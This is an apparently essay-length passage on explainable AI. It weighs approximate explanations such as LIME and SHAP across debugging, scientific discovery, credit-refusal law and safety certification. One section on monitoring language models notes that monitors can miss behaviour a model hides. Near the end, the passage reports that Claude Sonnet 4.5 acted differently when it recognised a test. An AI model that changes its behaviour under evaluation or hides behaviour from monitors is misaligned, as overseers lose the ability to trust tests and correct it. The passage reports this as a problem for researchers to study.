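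Even specialists struggle with unedited diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) says most attribution graphs have too many nodes to interpret by hand. It groups features using fixed rules, so a researcher can check why each feature is in its group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label features, which is labour-intensive for people. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) offers some support for simplifying, though it studied logical explanations rather than circuits. It found that simplification improved people's understanding and that removing details reduced their mental effort.

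But grouping features and labelling the groups makes the explanation approximate again. A reader of the diagram sees the word "Texas" instead of the features behind it, and has to trust that the label fits. So even when a circuit is perfectly accurate, readers might get only an approximate summary of it.

People's training affects which explanations they can use. Barez and colleagues warn that domain experts may find an explanation opaque even if interpretability researchers understand it, or vice versa. For example, a doctor might understand a list of symptoms that means little to an engineer, but not a diagram that the engineer finds obvious. They recommend comparing people's accuracy with and without an explanation, but note that such studies are usually expensive.

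## Which uses can accept an approximate explanation

Readers often end up with a simplified account of a model, even when the explanation behind it is exact. Several philosophers have defended post hoc methods such as LIME by comparing them to the simplified accounts that scientists rely on.

### The defence from idealisation

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to an objection from critics such as Rudin, which he sets out in three steps:

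1. An explanation like LIME's is a second model that computes a different function from the original.
2. The second model sometimes gives different outputs.
3. A second model with both of these faults probably gives little understanding of the original.

Fleisher agrees that LIME has both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because many good scientific models share them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No real gas fits this description exactly, but students who learn the law still understand gases better than before.

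A biological model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours is even less realistic, since it assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, which makes it easier to see that sharing food benefits a bat when other bats share in return.

Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help in the same ways. A linear model is simple enough to work through by hand. Setting a factor to zero shows people that they can ignore it. The gas law does this with molecular attraction, and LIME does it by greying out parts of an image. Leaving out factors that do matter can also make one pattern easier to see. The bat model leaves out chance, and LIME leaves out large changes to the input because people usually want to know about small ones. A bad model can also be simple, so Fleisher adds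 that we should judge these explanations as we judge scientific models, partly by how well they predict.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for explanations in science. Oh's principle of "bounded factivity" is that an explanation can be true within limits, provided its users know where it departs from the truth. Oh also points out that Rudin's readable models only approximate the world, so people who accept them already accept approximations. That is a good reply for a scientist studying the world, but not for an applicant asking why a bank refused her. If a readable model made the decision, a description of that model can explain the decision exactly, even if the model is wrong about borrowers.

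The defence also helps against Afroogh and colleagues' argument that post hoc explanation leads to an infinite regress. They argue that if a second model is an incomplete account of the first, people need a third to explain how the two relate, then a fourth, and so on. But a bank can find out how well the second model fits without a third, by running both models on the same applicants and comparing the outputs.

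### Whether users know the limits

The comparison with science depends on people knowing where an idealisation fails. Fleisher notes that scientists understand the limits of the gas law well. They can calculate them with the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the gas law gives a pressure 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation in 25 litres, and 25% higher in half a litre. An engineer can check the size of the error before deciding which equation to use.

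A LIME explanation often comes without a check of how closely it fits the model's output, so someone who sees only the weights can't tell how far off it is. Even a figure for the average fit doesn't show which cases the explanation gets wrong. Even exact SHAP scores may not show what a small change to the input would do.

Zeros in an explanation are also harder to interpret than zeros in physics. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, so she recognises that the ideal gas law deliberately sets this attraction to zero. An applicant who sees no score for her credit history can't tell whether the model doesn't use it or LIME dropped it to keep the list short.

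Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that some are easy to manipulate, so successful uses may be rare for now. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents these methods from giving understanding. Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet. Their defence therefore refutes the claim that approximations can't give understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation does.

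In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez also points out that a scientist's toy model of a gas describes the gas itself, as a detailed model does. A surrogate describes another model, which may itself track only correlations. He therefore judges a surrogate by whether it helps people use the original model and draw correct conclusions about it. He prefers simple global surrogates, such as short lists of rules, to local explanations, which can change when the input data shifts, even if the model's performance does not. But he accepts that a small change in the training data can alter an entire decision tree used as a global surrogate, and that only user studies can show when a tree has become too big to help.

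The same difference also gives explainers an advantage over scientists. A bank can run its model on as many invented applicants as it likes, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of bats. This makes the limits of an explanation easier to find than those of most scientific theories. Anchors show some of these limits, namely which cases a rule covers and how often it holds. Testing a LIME explanation on new cases is also easy, so a developer has little reason to share one untested.

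### What an error costs and who would notice

How much these unknown limits matter depends on what people do with the explanation.

| Use | Cost of a wrong explanation | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs and data leaks | Wasted hours, or a bug that stays in the model | Usually for a false alarm, often not for a missed bug |
| Forming scientific hypotheses | A failed experiment | Yes, if researchers run the experiment |
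| Explaining a refusal of credit | The applicant fixes the wrong thing or can't contest the decision | Rarely |
| Certifying safety-critical parts | Possibly deaths | Perhaps only after an accident |
| Monitoring language models | Harmful behaviour goes undetected | Not if the model hides it |

### Finding bugs and data leaks

Developers can use feature attribution to look for bugs because they can test what it suggests. When LIME highlighted the snow behind a wolf, a developer could have checked whether the classifier relied on the snow by replacing the background, without having to trust LIME. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want to stop giving end users post hoc explanations, would keep them for debugging.

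Some detectors of toxic language flag harmless text that mentions groups such as Muslims. An explanation that listed the names of those groups as important features would lead a developer directly to the fault. Afroogh and colleagues use this example to argue that an explanation would hide the fault, but it would do so only for someone who took "important" to mean "justified".

An example from neuroradiology is harder to interpret. A model chose scanning protocols from text, and researchers used gradients to highlight the words that mattered. Removing those words made the model much less accurate, so they did matter. But experts found that the highlighted words often left out decisive clinical cues. Either the model didn't use these cues or the highlighting failed to show that it did, and developers would have to test the cues separately to find out which.

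An explanation that looks normal is much weaker evidence about a model than one that looks suspicious. According to Afroogh and colleagues, explanations of a sepsis model led physicians to rely on it too much. The model was later found to be detecting patterns in hospital workflow and had not learned how the disease works. Developers hope explanations will expose this kind of data leak, but these did not.

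### Forming scientific hypotheses

Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and co-workers. They trained models on stained sections of human pancreas, then used attention and attribution maps to see which tissue the models relied on. The best model focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than the insulin-producing beta cells that dominate most accounts of the disease.

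The maps also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

An approximate explanation is acceptable here because the evidence for this difference comes from the measurements and would stand even if the maps of the model were inaccurate. The proposed cause, chemical signals from the fat cells that affect the islets, is still a hypothesis. The finding about beta cells depends more on the explanation, although the researchers also found that models given other markers predicted the disease better.

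The harm from approximation is harder to see in science, because a poor map may hide a good hypothesis without anyone knowing. Oh also acknowledges relying mainly on this one case.

### Explaining a refusal of credit

Applicants usually can't test the explanations they receive. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. But the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. A Vienna court found clear signs that the information was factually wrong.

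This customer could at least see that something was wrong. If the firm had blamed a low income, she would have had little reason to doubt the explanation, even if it was false.

Fleisher holds that the reasons a lender gives must be true. If a bank cites low income when something else drove the decision, the bank has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. An idealised account may help them understand credit models in general, but it can't replace the actual reason for the decision.

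A bank can often give a rejected applicant an exact statement about the model with little computation. For example, it might tell her that the model would have approved her if her income had been 45,000 and everything else had stayed the same. The bank can check this by running the model once. The statement doesn't approximate the model, though it doesn't give the full reason for the refusal, and a higher income might also change her other features.

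### What the law requires

The Austrian dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions like this one. The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, however complex the calculation is. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

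The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation of some other procedure, but the Court set no standard for how closely the explanation must match the one used. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own score, so that the customer could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not make this list a general requirement.

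Páez suggests that simple surrogates could help firms comply with the Regulation. After this ruling, a surrogate that describes the model well on average would probably not be enough if it misdescribed the customer's own case.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 sets no measure of fidelity either.

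The right in Article 86 appears to be in force already, but applicants may struggle to use it before the rules for classifying systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. A 2026 amendment delayed the classification rules until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

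In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under its official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is the most explicit accuracy requirement in the three laws, but it sets no numerical threshold.

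The commentary also accepts more than one way to choose the reasons from a credit score. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who narrowly passed. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. Her main shortfall is income if applicants who narrowly passed average 20 and 18, but credit history if all applicants average 16 and 21. Both answers are accurate, so the choice of reference group affects the reasons given under the law, as it affects SHAP values.

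### Certifying safety-critical parts

Approximate explanations are most dangerous where a rare failure could kill someone, because an explanation that passes every test can still be wrong about that failure. Guaranteed explanations suit this use better in principle, but the published ones mostly cover small research networks and slight changes to the input.

A proof about behaviour may be more useful for certification than an explanation such as a heat map, which can't reliably show that a network meets a safety requirement or find an input that breaks one. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that the networks met several safety requirements and found an input for which one network broke another requirement.

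A sound approximation is still acceptable here, because it may cost engineers time but can't lead them to certify something false.

### Monitoring language models

Methods for monitoring language models are approximate, and some explain very little. One linear probe, for example, detected harmful requests better than a small set of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but it explains little about the model. A developer can accept such a probe as an alarm if people investigate what it flags. However, the developer can measure its miss rate only for the kinds of attack in the test data, so an approximate account of a model's internals is a poor reason to remove other safeguards.

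Afroogh and colleagues describe a further problem with AI agents, which choose which tools to use and in what order. If several agents together leak private data, an explanation of one model's output can't show the sequence of steps that caused the leak. They recommend tamper-resistant logs and software that enforces rules while the agents run. A complete log records exactly what the agents did, but not why they did it.

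### Checking outputs instead of explaining models

In their February 2026 position paper, Afroogh and colleagues propose that organisations verify a model's outputs and stop trying to explain opaque models to end users. Experts in each field would develop standard tests, certify how well a system performs under controlled conditions and keep auditing its predictions after release. They compare this to medicine, where patients take prescribed drugs without knowing how they work because they trust their doctors and pharmacists.

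Afroogh and colleagues also reject the compromise of having experts approve the explanations. They argue that an expert who approves an explanation that misdescribes the model only endorses misinformation. This is a strong argument against asking a doctor whether a heat map looks medically sensible, because a sensible map may still misdescribe the model. It doesn't apply when a solver or an experiment checks the explanation against the model itself.

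Verifying outputs works well when the right answer soon becomes known, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis. But people can't always check outputs. For example, a bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid a loan.

Ruling out rare failures also takes an impractical number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million random cases without a failure. Even then, the result applies only if the cases in actual use resemble the test cases.

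A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Researchers measured this effect by changing the model's internal activations, so in that case they needed to look inside the model to interpret its outputs.

Afroogh and colleagues warn that expert review could create bottlenecks, introduce a profession's biases and give powerful groups control over who counts as an expert. Experts may also disagree about contentious questions because their values differ, and more testing won't settle those disagreements.

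Verification also can't replace an explanation for someone who wants to contest a decision. If the Austrian customer had received a certificate showing that Dun & Bradstreet's scores were accurate on average, she still would not have known which of her data counted against her or whether the firm had made a mistake in her case.
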